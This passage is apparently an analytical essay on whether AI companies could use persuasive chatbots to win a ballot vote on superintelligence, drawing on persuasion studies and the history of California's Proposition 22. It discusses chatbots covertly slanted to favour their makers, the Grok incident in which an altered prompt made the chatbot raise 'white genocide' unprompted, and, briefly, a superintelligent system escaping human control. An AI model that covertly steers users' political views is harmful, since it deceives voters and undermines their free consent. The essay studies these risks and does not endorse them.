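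Opponents could build a persuasive chatbot too, but they would lack an app that voters already have open. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be, and used it to pick the best of several replies from Llama 3.1 8B, a free model small enough to run on a laptop. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat an older version of GPT-4o.

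### How well the results would hold up in a campaign

The models in these experiments are well over a year old. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that newer models beat even elite debaters. If unions relied on phone calls and texts again, as they did in 2020, they might lose to an AI company in one-to-one persuasion as well as in advertising.

Other experiments found less benefit from conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds, and found practically no difference in their effects. If a short video works as well as a conversation, a company with plenty of money has little need for a chatbot. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored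 nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues had a far larger sample, so they are more likely to be right that conversation adds something, and the disagreement is mainly about how much it adds.

The effects also fade. In the British study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. Lin and colleagues found that about 34% of the effect in the United States remained after roughly 41 days. That is durable by the standards of political advertising, but a company would still have to reach people shortly before they voted, or repeatedly.

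A bigger difficulty is that participants in these studies had agreed to talk about politics, usually for money. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a critical bottleneck, because it is unclear how many people would choose to have a long, fact-filled political conversation with an AI. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) provides some evidence that AI can influence what people do as well as what they think. But no field experiment appears to have randomly assigned voters to a persuasive chatbot during a real campaign and compared the official results, as Rogers and Middleton did with mail in Oregon.

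No study appears to have tested a chatbot whose users know that its maker will gain from the vote. Lin and colleagues told American participants that the AI in their experiments was "neutral and non-judgemental", according to the study's supplement, although a press release from Nature Asia (2025) says participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. The results may therefore be a better guide to a chatbot with a hidden slant than to one that campaigns openly.

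### How many votes a chatbot could move

To estimate roughly how much these effects could change a result, suppose that 17 million people vote on a measure, about as many as voted on Proposition 22, and that 30% of them, or 5.1 million, use one company's chatbot. If a fifth of those users, or 1.02 million, discuss the measure with it, and the conversations raise their support for the company's side by five percentage points, 51,000 people would change their vote, or 0.3% of the total.

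If 51,000 voters switch sides, the margin changes by 102,000 votes, because each switch subtracts a vote from one side and adds one to the other. Overcoming Proposition 22's margin of 2.9 million would have taken about 29 times as many switched votes.

The calculation multiplies its assumptions, so doubling any one of them doubles the result, and the assumption that could be furthest from the truth matters most.

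| What changes | Voters who use the chatbot | Users who discuss the measure | Shift (points) | Votes switched | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 20% | 5 | 51,000 | 0.3% |
| Twice as many users | 60% | 20% | 5 | 102,000 | 0.6% |
| Smaller shift, as in the US presidential study | 30% | 20% | 2 | 20,400 | 0.1% |
| Larger shift | 30% | 20% | 10 | 102,000 | 0.6% |
| Few users bring it up | 30% | 5% | 5 | 12,750 | 0.1% |
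| Every user discusses it | 30% | 100% | 5 | 255,000 | 1.5% |
| Every user discusses it, with a larger shift | 30% | 100% | 10 | 510,000 | 3.0% |

The share of users who discuss the measure matters most because it could be several times too high or too low, while the other two assumptions are probably right to within a factor of two or three. The starting assumption implies that 6% of all voters discuss one measure with one chatbot. Pew found that only 8% of adults were using any chatbot for any information about the 2026 elections, so 6% is probably too high if the company just waits for questions. Anthropic reported that less than 1% of conversations with Claude touched on elections before the 2024 presidential vote. That figure counts conversations, not people, so it can't be used directly in the table, but it also suggests that politics is a minor use.

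If the company raised the subject itself, many more users might discuss it, so agents and notifications could matter more than the quality of the chatbot's arguments. A banner shown to all 5.1 million users would also switch 51,000 votes if it persuaded one in a hundred.

Even the highest figure in the table would have left Proposition 22 winning by almost two million votes. Much smaller numbers could decide a close contest. On the mid-November count, Proposition 42, the ban on wealth taxes, would have failed if about 1.3% of voters had switched. On these assumptions, a chatbot that discussed the measure with every user could have changed that many votes, but one that discussed it only when asked could not.

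### What the companies' own rules allow

The largest AI companies currently restrict political uses of their products. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbids using the company's services to mass-produce messages "for or against a candidate, political party, or ballot measure". Banned uses include campaign emails, texts, "push notifications" and "public-facing campaign chatbots". Campaigns may still use ChatGPT for internal work, such as summarising polls or drafting a speech that a person will give.

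Uber's 2020 campaign would have broken these rules if it had used OpenAI's products to write or send its notifications. But the rules govern what users do with the products and don't expressly stop OpenAI from putting its own message in ChatGPT.

OpenAI has made other promises that would be hard to reconcile with such a message. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) commits the company to keeping ChatGPT's answers "politically neutral" and says the model shouldn't hide relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge users. It also bans political advertising on the platform, though only for "this cycle". OpenAI says its limits on campaigning are meant to give the public "more time to adapt to AI", which suggests it may eventually relax them.

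Anthropic has already relaxed its rules on political use. Its *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) prohibited any use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying. By April 2026, the company was treating requests to create campaign content as legitimate in its safety tests, and the bans it listed covered deceptive campaigns, voter fraud and misinformation about voting. There are good reasons for the change, since a small campaign can benefit from help with writing. But it also shows that a company can rewrite these rules between one presidential election and the next.

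Anthropic also publishes tests of political neutrality, which compare how its models respond to views from across the political spectrum. Two of the models scored 95% and 96%. A chatbot could treat Democrats and Republicans equally and still favour its maker on a question like superintelligence, on which the parties are not clearly divided.

### Why the advantage may be smaller than it looks

Outsiders would have a fair chance of catching a company that slanted its chatbot's answers. Researchers can put the same question to several chatbots thousands of times and compare the results, much as Innovating for the Public Good did. Crude attempts are especially easy to spot. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users noticed within hours, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions.

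A subtle slant would be harder to prove. If a chatbot left out one good argument, the company could call it an ordinary mistake, and chatbots make enough mistakes for that to be believable. Testers with new accounts might also miss answers that depended on a user's history.

A company's employees might be the first to expose a change in how its chatbot answers questions about a ballot measure. The change would take the cooperation of several engineers, any of whom could tell a reporter. An Uber engineer's public opposition to Proposition 22 didn't stop the campaign, but in 2018 Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon after thousands of employees signed a letter against the work.

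Voters can also ask a rival company's chatbot. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) had models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI argue assigned positions on the minimum wage and immigration, so any of these companies' products can be used to persuade. If one company's chatbot argued against a prohibition and another's argued for it, their effects might largely cancel out. Competition would offset much less of the persuasion if every large company opposed the measure, and few people are likely to ask two chatbots the same question.

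Distrust could limit a chatbot's influence even if nobody proved it was biased. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested whether ChatGPT could correct people's misconceptions about economics in a three-round conversation, and found it less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine a campaigner or an AI chatbot contacting them about an issue they cared about. They viewed the contact less favourably when it was meant to persuade them, and also when it came from an AI. The No campaign in 2020 could do little about Uber's pop-ups, but opponents of an AI company could make its chatbot less persuasive by reminding voters who had made it.

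An AI company would have to choose whether to disclose that its chatbot was arguing for the company's side, a choice Uber didn't face. Many voters would discount the arguments if the company labelled them as its own. Hiding the slant might persuade more people, but a leak before the election could make the chatbot's hidden bias the main argument for regulating it.

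## Whether a victory won this way is public consent

When a union and four drivers sued to overturn Proposition 22 in January 2021, a Yes campaign spokesperson replied by quoting a driver who called the result "the clear democratic will of the people". Whittaker and Dubal had called this way of making laws "anti-democratic". Ballotpedia records both remarks. An AI company that won a vote on superintelligence would probably make the same claim as the Yes campaign, because the Statement on Superintelligence asks for "strong public buy-in".

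The argument that such a victory isn't consent borrows its standard from medicine. A patient's signature doesn't count for much if the doctor hid the risks, threatened to stop treating her, or won't let her change her mind. Applied to a ballot measure, the argument runs:

- Voters must know roughly what they are agreeing to.
- They must be free of pressure from an interested party that controls a service they rely on.
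- They must be able to withdraw their consent later.
- Proposition 22 failed at least one of these conditions, so its passage was not public consent.

The standard for public consent can't be as strict as the one in medicine, because hardly any election would meet it. Every election includes voters who haven't read the measure, and the result binds people who voted against the measure. A more reasonable test is whether misinformation or pressure affected enough voters to change the result, and whether the winning side was responsible.

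### What voters knew

California's 1988 election, which was also expensive, offers evidence that voters can decide sensibly without knowing much. The ballot included five complicated insurance measures. Insurers spent more than $65 million, trial lawyers $15 million and consumer activists $2 million, according to the political science blogger jbroad. The insurers passed some of their money through groups that sounded as if they represented consumers.

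Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed voters about what each measure would do and where the insurance industry stood on it. Voters who knew little about the measures but knew the industry's position voted almost exactly like well-informed voters, differing by less than 2.5 percentage points on every measure. Among badly informed voters who didn't know the industry's position, the difference was between 8 and 49 points.

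jbroad re-analysed the data and found the same pattern, but weaker. Lupia's scoring gave people credit for leaving wrong answers blank, so more than half of simulated guessers would have counted as well informed. With stricter scoring, badly informed voters who knew the insurers' position differed from the best-informed group by 3 to 8 points, compared with 11 to 36 for those who didn't know it. People who know where an industry stands may be unusual in other ways, so the survey doesn't prove that this knowledge changed their votes.

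Californians could easily find out who was behind Proposition 22, since the opponents' summary in the Secretary of State's voter guide named Uber, Lyft and DoorDash. But this knowledge was less useful than it had been in the 1988 vote on car insurance, when drivers could guess that insurers wanted to charge them more. Uber's customers shared the company's interest in cheap rides, so they could learn little from its support about whether the measure was good for Uber's drivers.

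Voters who cared about drivers needed to know what drivers would gain or lose. Carlos Ramos, the Lyft driver who organised against the measure, said in KTVU's *How Prop 22 will affect app drivers trying to make ends meet* that people left their polling places "thinking that they were helping drivers". The 40% of Yes voters who said in Mitchell's survey that they were voting for livable wages may be among the people he described.

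Voters could also know who sponsored the measure without knowing about its less prominent clauses. Under one clause, any law letting an organisation such as a union represent drivers would count as an amendment and need a seven-eighths vote, which made such a law very hard to pass. The union and drivers who sued argued that this had "grossly deceived the voters". The official ballot summary, which Ballotpedia reproduces, mentions neither the clause nor the seven-eighths rule. The summary is 87 words long and, by a standard readability formula, suitable for someone with about 18 years of schooling.

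Most voters probably understood that a Yes vote would keep drivers as contractors. They are much less likely to have knowingly agreed to restrict drivers' ability to unionise.

### Pressure from the companies

Uber and Lyft had a constitutional right to campaign. Massachusetts once made it a crime for banks and business corporations to spend money on most ballot measures. The First National Bank of Boston and four other companies challenged the law because they wanted to advertise against a proposal to allow a graduated income tax. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the law violated the First Amendment. Justice Lewis Powell wrote for the majority that the value of speech in informing the public "does not depend upon the identity of its source".

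Ballotpedia's *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* quotes the dissent by Justice Byron White, who argued that corporate political spending does not express the shareholders' own views, especially when the issue has no material connection with the company's business. This objection is weaker against Uber, because Proposition 22 was about its business. The Massachusetts law that the Court struck down made an exception for measures that materially affected a company, so Uber could probably have campaigned even under that law.

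Lawful speech can still put pressure on the people who hear it. A landlord may lawfully tell tenants that he will sell their building if rent control passes. Tenants who then vote against it may be doing so because they fear losing their homes.

Whether the victory was public consent depends largely on whether the companies were warning voters or threatening them. The US Supreme Court drew this distinction for employers in *NLRB v. Gissel Packing Co.* (1969), holding that an employer may predict the harmful effects of a union only if it has objective grounds and the effects would be beyond its control. The rule doesn't apply to ballot measures, but it is a useful comparison. Uber's prediction of higher fares would probably pass, because employees cost more than contractors. Its talk of suspending the service is more doubtful, because Uber itself would have made that decision.

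The unions also had an interest in the result. They paid for the No campaign and stood to gain members if drivers became employees. This is a good reply to a general objection to self-interested campaigning, but it doesn't answer the narrower complaint about control of a service, because people didn't rely on the unions for rides.

Uber also could not punish individual riders for voting No, because ballots are secret. The judge who refused to stop Uber's messages to drivers noted that nobody had named a driver Uber had punished. But the companies could withdraw the service from everyone. For most riders that was a fairly mild threat, and seven million people voted No despite it. Drivers had more to fear because they could lose their income, but there were too few of them to decide the result.

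### Whether voters could change their minds

Critics often cite the seven-eighths rule as evidence that the companies wanted to make their victory permanent. The legislature needs 70 votes in the 80-member Assembly and 35 in the 40-member Senate to amend the measure, so six senators can block any amendment. An amendment must also further the measure's purposes, and under its text, changing drivers' contractor status never does. Even a unanimous legislature couldn't make drivers employees without another public vote.

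But without the seven-eighths rule, legislators would have needed voters' approval for any amendment to the measure. The rule gave them a little more power, though not enough to be much use.

Voters can repeal Proposition 22 by a simple majority, through a new initiative or a measure that the legislature puts on the ballot. They are legally free to withdraw their consent, but opponents would have to campaign against companies that far outspent them last time, and these opponents went to court instead.

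The lead plaintiff was Hector Castellanos, the driver who had also sued Uber over its pop-ups. His case depended on workers' compensation, the insurance that covers employees who get hurt at work. California's constitution gives the legislature "plenary power, unlimited by any provision of this Constitution" to set up that system. Proposition 22 took drivers out of that system by making them contractors. The plaintiffs argued that if an ordinary initiative could do this, the legislature's power was not unlimited.

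Judge Frank Roesch of the Alameda County Superior Court agreed in August 2021. He ruled that voters could limit this power only by amending the constitution, which takes more signatures than an ordinary law. He declared all of Proposition 22 unenforceable, because its own terms void the rest if the contractor clause is invalid. A divided Court of Appeal reversed the main part of his ruling in March 2023. The dissenting judge, Jon Streeter, thought the measure was an attempt to amend the constitution disguised as an ordinary law.

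The California Supreme Court unanimously upheld the contractor clause on 25 July 2024. In *Castellanos v. State of California*, Justice Goodwin Liu (2024) reasoned that the legislature's "unlimited" power over workers' compensation can't be literally unlimited, since even the plaintiffs accepted that the governor could veto a bill on the subject. Voters had added the word in 1918 to protect the existing compensation system from legal challenges, and nothing suggested that they meant to give up their own power to make laws by initiative. Voters therefore share the power with the legislature and may undo what it did in AB 5.

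Liu left open whether the legislature could give drivers workers' compensation while they remained contractors, and whether the seven-eighths rule could prevent that. The attorney general, who was defending the measure, conceded that the rule "may be constitutionally problematic" in that situation. The Court also didn't decide whether the campaign had misled anyone. *Castellanos* establishes that voters had the power to pass the contractor clause, and that power didn't depend on whether they understood it.

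The 2023 appeal ruling mattered more to drivers in striking out the clause on who could represent them. In 2025 the legislature passed AB 1340, which lets drivers unionise while remaining contractors. Uber called the law a "historic compromise" (Turner, 2026, *California Uber, Lyft drivers win union recognition*, CBS). The state's labour board had recognised the California Gig Workers Union by late September 2026 (Leathley, 2026, *California's Lyft and Uber drivers union is official*).

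So judges and legislators reversed the part of Proposition 22 that voters were least likely to have known about. The union still has to negotiate a contract. Kreidler (2026) pointed out in *CA Rideshare Drivers Are Set for Union Certification* that Amazon and Starbucks had so far kept their workers from getting a first contract.

### What drivers earned afterwards

Estimates of drivers' pay under Proposition 22 run from about $6 to $37 an hour, mostly because researchers count different things. *Gig Passenger and Delivery Driver Pay in Five Metro Areas* (Jacobs, Reich and colleagues, 2024) shows how the same records can produce both high and low figures. The Ford Foundation funded the study, which was done at the University of California, Berkeley. The data cover 1,088 drivers over two weeks in January 2022 and come from Gridwise, an independent app that drivers use to track their earnings.

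The table gives median hourly pay in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, including tips.

| What the figure measures | Passenger drivers ($) | Delivery drivers ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per engaged hour | 35.62 | 31.35 |
| Pay per hour, including waiting time | 24.07 | 21.10 |
| The same, after vehicle expenses | 9.09 | 13.62 |
| The same, after allowing for payroll taxes and employee benefits | 7.63 | 11.43 |

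The local minimum wage was between $15 and $16.32. Vehicle expenses make the largest difference for passenger drivers. Jacobs and colleagues used the federal tax rate of 58.5 cents a mile, which includes the costs of owning and running a car. The companies argue that most drivers would own a car anyway. Using the 30 cents a mile that drivers originally received under Proposition 22 instead raises delivery drivers' earnings after expenses from $13.62 to $17.12.

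The companies' coalition commissioned its own study from Berkeley Research Group, a consultancy that isn't part of UC Berkeley. The study, *Economic Impact of App-Based Rideshare and Delivery Network Platforms in California, 2023* (Lewin, Hamm and Kim, 2025), used the companies' data and found average pay of $37.40 per engaged hour, including tips but before expenses. This is close to the figure in the first row of the table, so the two sides largely agree on gross pay.

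The two studies differ on expenses. Lewin and colleagues suggested that drivers would keep more than $33.60 an hour if expenses took 10% of their earnings. For the passenger drivers in the Berkeley study, 10% would be about 10 cents a mile, which probably wouldn't pay for the petrol in most cars. The Yes campaign had already quoted William Hamm, one of the Lewin report's three authors, in the 2020 voter guide, where he predicted that hundreds of thousands of jobs would disappear if drivers couldn't be contractors.

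The lowest estimate, $6.20 an hour, comes from a study that Rideshare Drivers United backed. McCullough, Dolber and colleagues (2022) did the study for the National Equity Atlas, a project of the research and advocacy group PolicyLink and the University of Southern California. Fifty-five drivers recorded their work through an app for six weeks in late 2021, though the estimate apparently rests on only 21 of them. Drivers who volunteer through a group that opposed the measure may not be typical, but the Berkeley researchers got a similar figure for passenger drivers, $7.63, from a separate, larger set of records.

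Before the vote, the companies had promoted a much higher forecast. Protect App-Based Drivers and Services' *Prop 22 would lead to hourly earnings well above California’s minimum wage* describes a study co-authored by the economist Christopher Thornberg of the University of California, Riverside. It predicted average earnings of $25.61 to $27.58 an hour after expenses and waiting time. The two Berkeley figures on that basis are $9.09 and $13.62, and even the more generous figure for delivery drivers is $17.12.

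None of these studies isolates the effect of Proposition 22. California's passenger drivers earned less after expenses than drivers in Boston, Chicago and Seattle, while its delivery drivers earned more. The guarantee may explain some of the difference, since 66% of DoorDash drivers received a payment to bring them up to the guaranteed minimum in those two weeks, compared with 5% of Uber's passenger drivers.

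Some drivers also had trouble getting what the measure promised. *California Companies Wrote Their Own Gig Worker Law* (2024), a CalMatters investigation published by The Markup, found that no state agency was making sure they received it. Workers had filed 54 claims related to the measure, and at least 32 were unresolved. The department that handles wage claims said it had no jurisdiction because *Castellanos* had confirmed that drivers weren't employees. The attorney general's office said it sued companies for systematic violations but didn't settle individual complaints.

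Few drivers seem to have received the health stipend. The National Equity Atlas' *Toward an Equitable App-based Economy* found that only 10% of the 531 drivers in a 2021 survey were getting one. Instacart told CalMatters that 11% of its California workers had qualified and 28% of those had claimed the money, or about 3% of all its workers in the state. Many drivers had insurance through another job, a spouse or the state, so those who didn't get the stipend weren't always uninsured. Uber said it had invested more than $1 billion in benefits under the measure.

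### Satisfied drivers and regretful voters

Company-funded surveys found that most drivers liked the law. In one that Uber commissioned from Benenson Strategy Group in March 2021, 82% of respondents were happy that the law had passed. That survey included only 378 drivers and, like Uber's survey before the vote, described employment as a "full-time, fixed schedule".

A later poll used better methods. Protect App-Based Drivers and Services' *New Poll Shows California App-Based Drivers Still Overwhelmingly Support Prop 22* (2023) reports that 83% of drivers supported the measure and 71% preferred to be contractors. The Mellman Group surveyed 1,021 people who had driven in the previous three months, and its invitations didn't reveal the subject. But the drivers chose whether to take part, and the poll left out those who had already quit.

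Low pay and high satisfaction can coexist because most drivers drive little. In the companies' 2023 data, 69% of drivers averaged less than five engaged hours a week on any one app, and only 7% averaged 20 or more. Someone who drives on Saturday evenings may value the flexibility and never calculate what the miles cost. Occasional drivers dominate any poll that counts every driver equally, as the 2020 surveys did. But in the Berkeley sample, which left out the most casual drivers, people working at least 32 hours a week provided 49% of passenger trips.

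Unhappy drivers have become more visible recently. Buhl (2026) reported in *California rideshare drivers join counterparts in unionization push* that low pay, rising petrol prices and secrecy about how the companies set pay had led drivers to try to unionise. A driver can join a union without wanting to be an employee, so the union's success doesn't contradict the polls.

Most voters don't seem to have regretted their choice. In a September 2021 poll released by the companies' coalition, Protect App-Based Drivers and Services, 59% said they would vote Yes again, almost exactly the share that had done so (*Proposition 22 Has Been Good for Drivers, Small Businesses + Californians*). But the Washington Post reported anecdotes of "buyer's remorse", and some individual drivers felt misled. One of them, Yasha Timenovich, told CalMatters that many drivers had voted for the measure but "what we were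 told was a lie".

The lack of widespread regret is only weak evidence of consent, because riders can't tell from an unchanged app and similar prices how much drivers are paid.

### A decision that voters might not be able to reverse

Badly informed votes are less dangerous when people can correct them. Drivers got back some of their bargaining rights without repealing Proposition 22. Two drivers also noticed that the state had failed to adjust the mileage payment for inflation. The state then published new rates, and drivers could expect back pay.

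Voters might not be able to reverse a decision to allow superintelligence. If a system escaped human control, a vote could not restore that control. Even if the system did no harm, other developers might learn how to build one, which would make a later ban harder to enforce. The possibility of permanent damage is a reason to require better-informed and freer consent than people would expect for a labour law.

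A ban on superintelligence is easier to undo than building it, since a later vote could lift the ban. But a ban would also do harm, some of which may be permanent. If superintelligence would have led to cures for major diseases, people who died during the delay would never benefit. A ban in one place could also leave the technology to less careful developers elsewhere. The case for waiting is strongest if researchers would use the time to learn how to control such a system, because otherwise the delay would harm the public without making it any safer.

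Voters might also find it harder to use the kind of shortcut Lupia studied. AI companies could be on both sides of a measure, and a company might support restrictions because it feared the technology or because it wanted to hold back a rival.

Californians would also be deciding for many other people. In 2020 they settled the working conditions of about a million drivers, most of whom probably agreed with the result. Superintelligence could affect everyone in the world, and Californians make up roughly 0.5% of the world's population.

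If AI companies defeated a prohibition, they would be wrong to describe the result as public buy-in. Some people would vote No because they thought the measure was badly written, or because they wanted development to slow down without stopping. A vote to lift an existing ban would be much clearer, because voting Yes would mean allowing companies to build superintelligence.

Even so, a flawed vote may be better than none. Without one, company executives and their investors decide whether to build superintelligence, within whatever limits legislators set after hearing from lobbyists. A public campaign would at least make the companies defend their plans, and they could lose, as Uber and Lyft did in Austin.

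A flawed vote could leave the public worse off if it gave a company authority it didn't have before. The app companies' coalition described its fight to keep Proposition 22 as upholding "the will of California voters", and Uber's chief executive promised after the election to campaign for similar laws elsewhere. In California the risk depends largely on who writes the measure. If voters rejected a prohibition on superintelligence, the legislature could still pass its own restrictions, but if they approved an initiative written by an AI company, the legislature could change it only with another public vote or on terms the company had put in the text.
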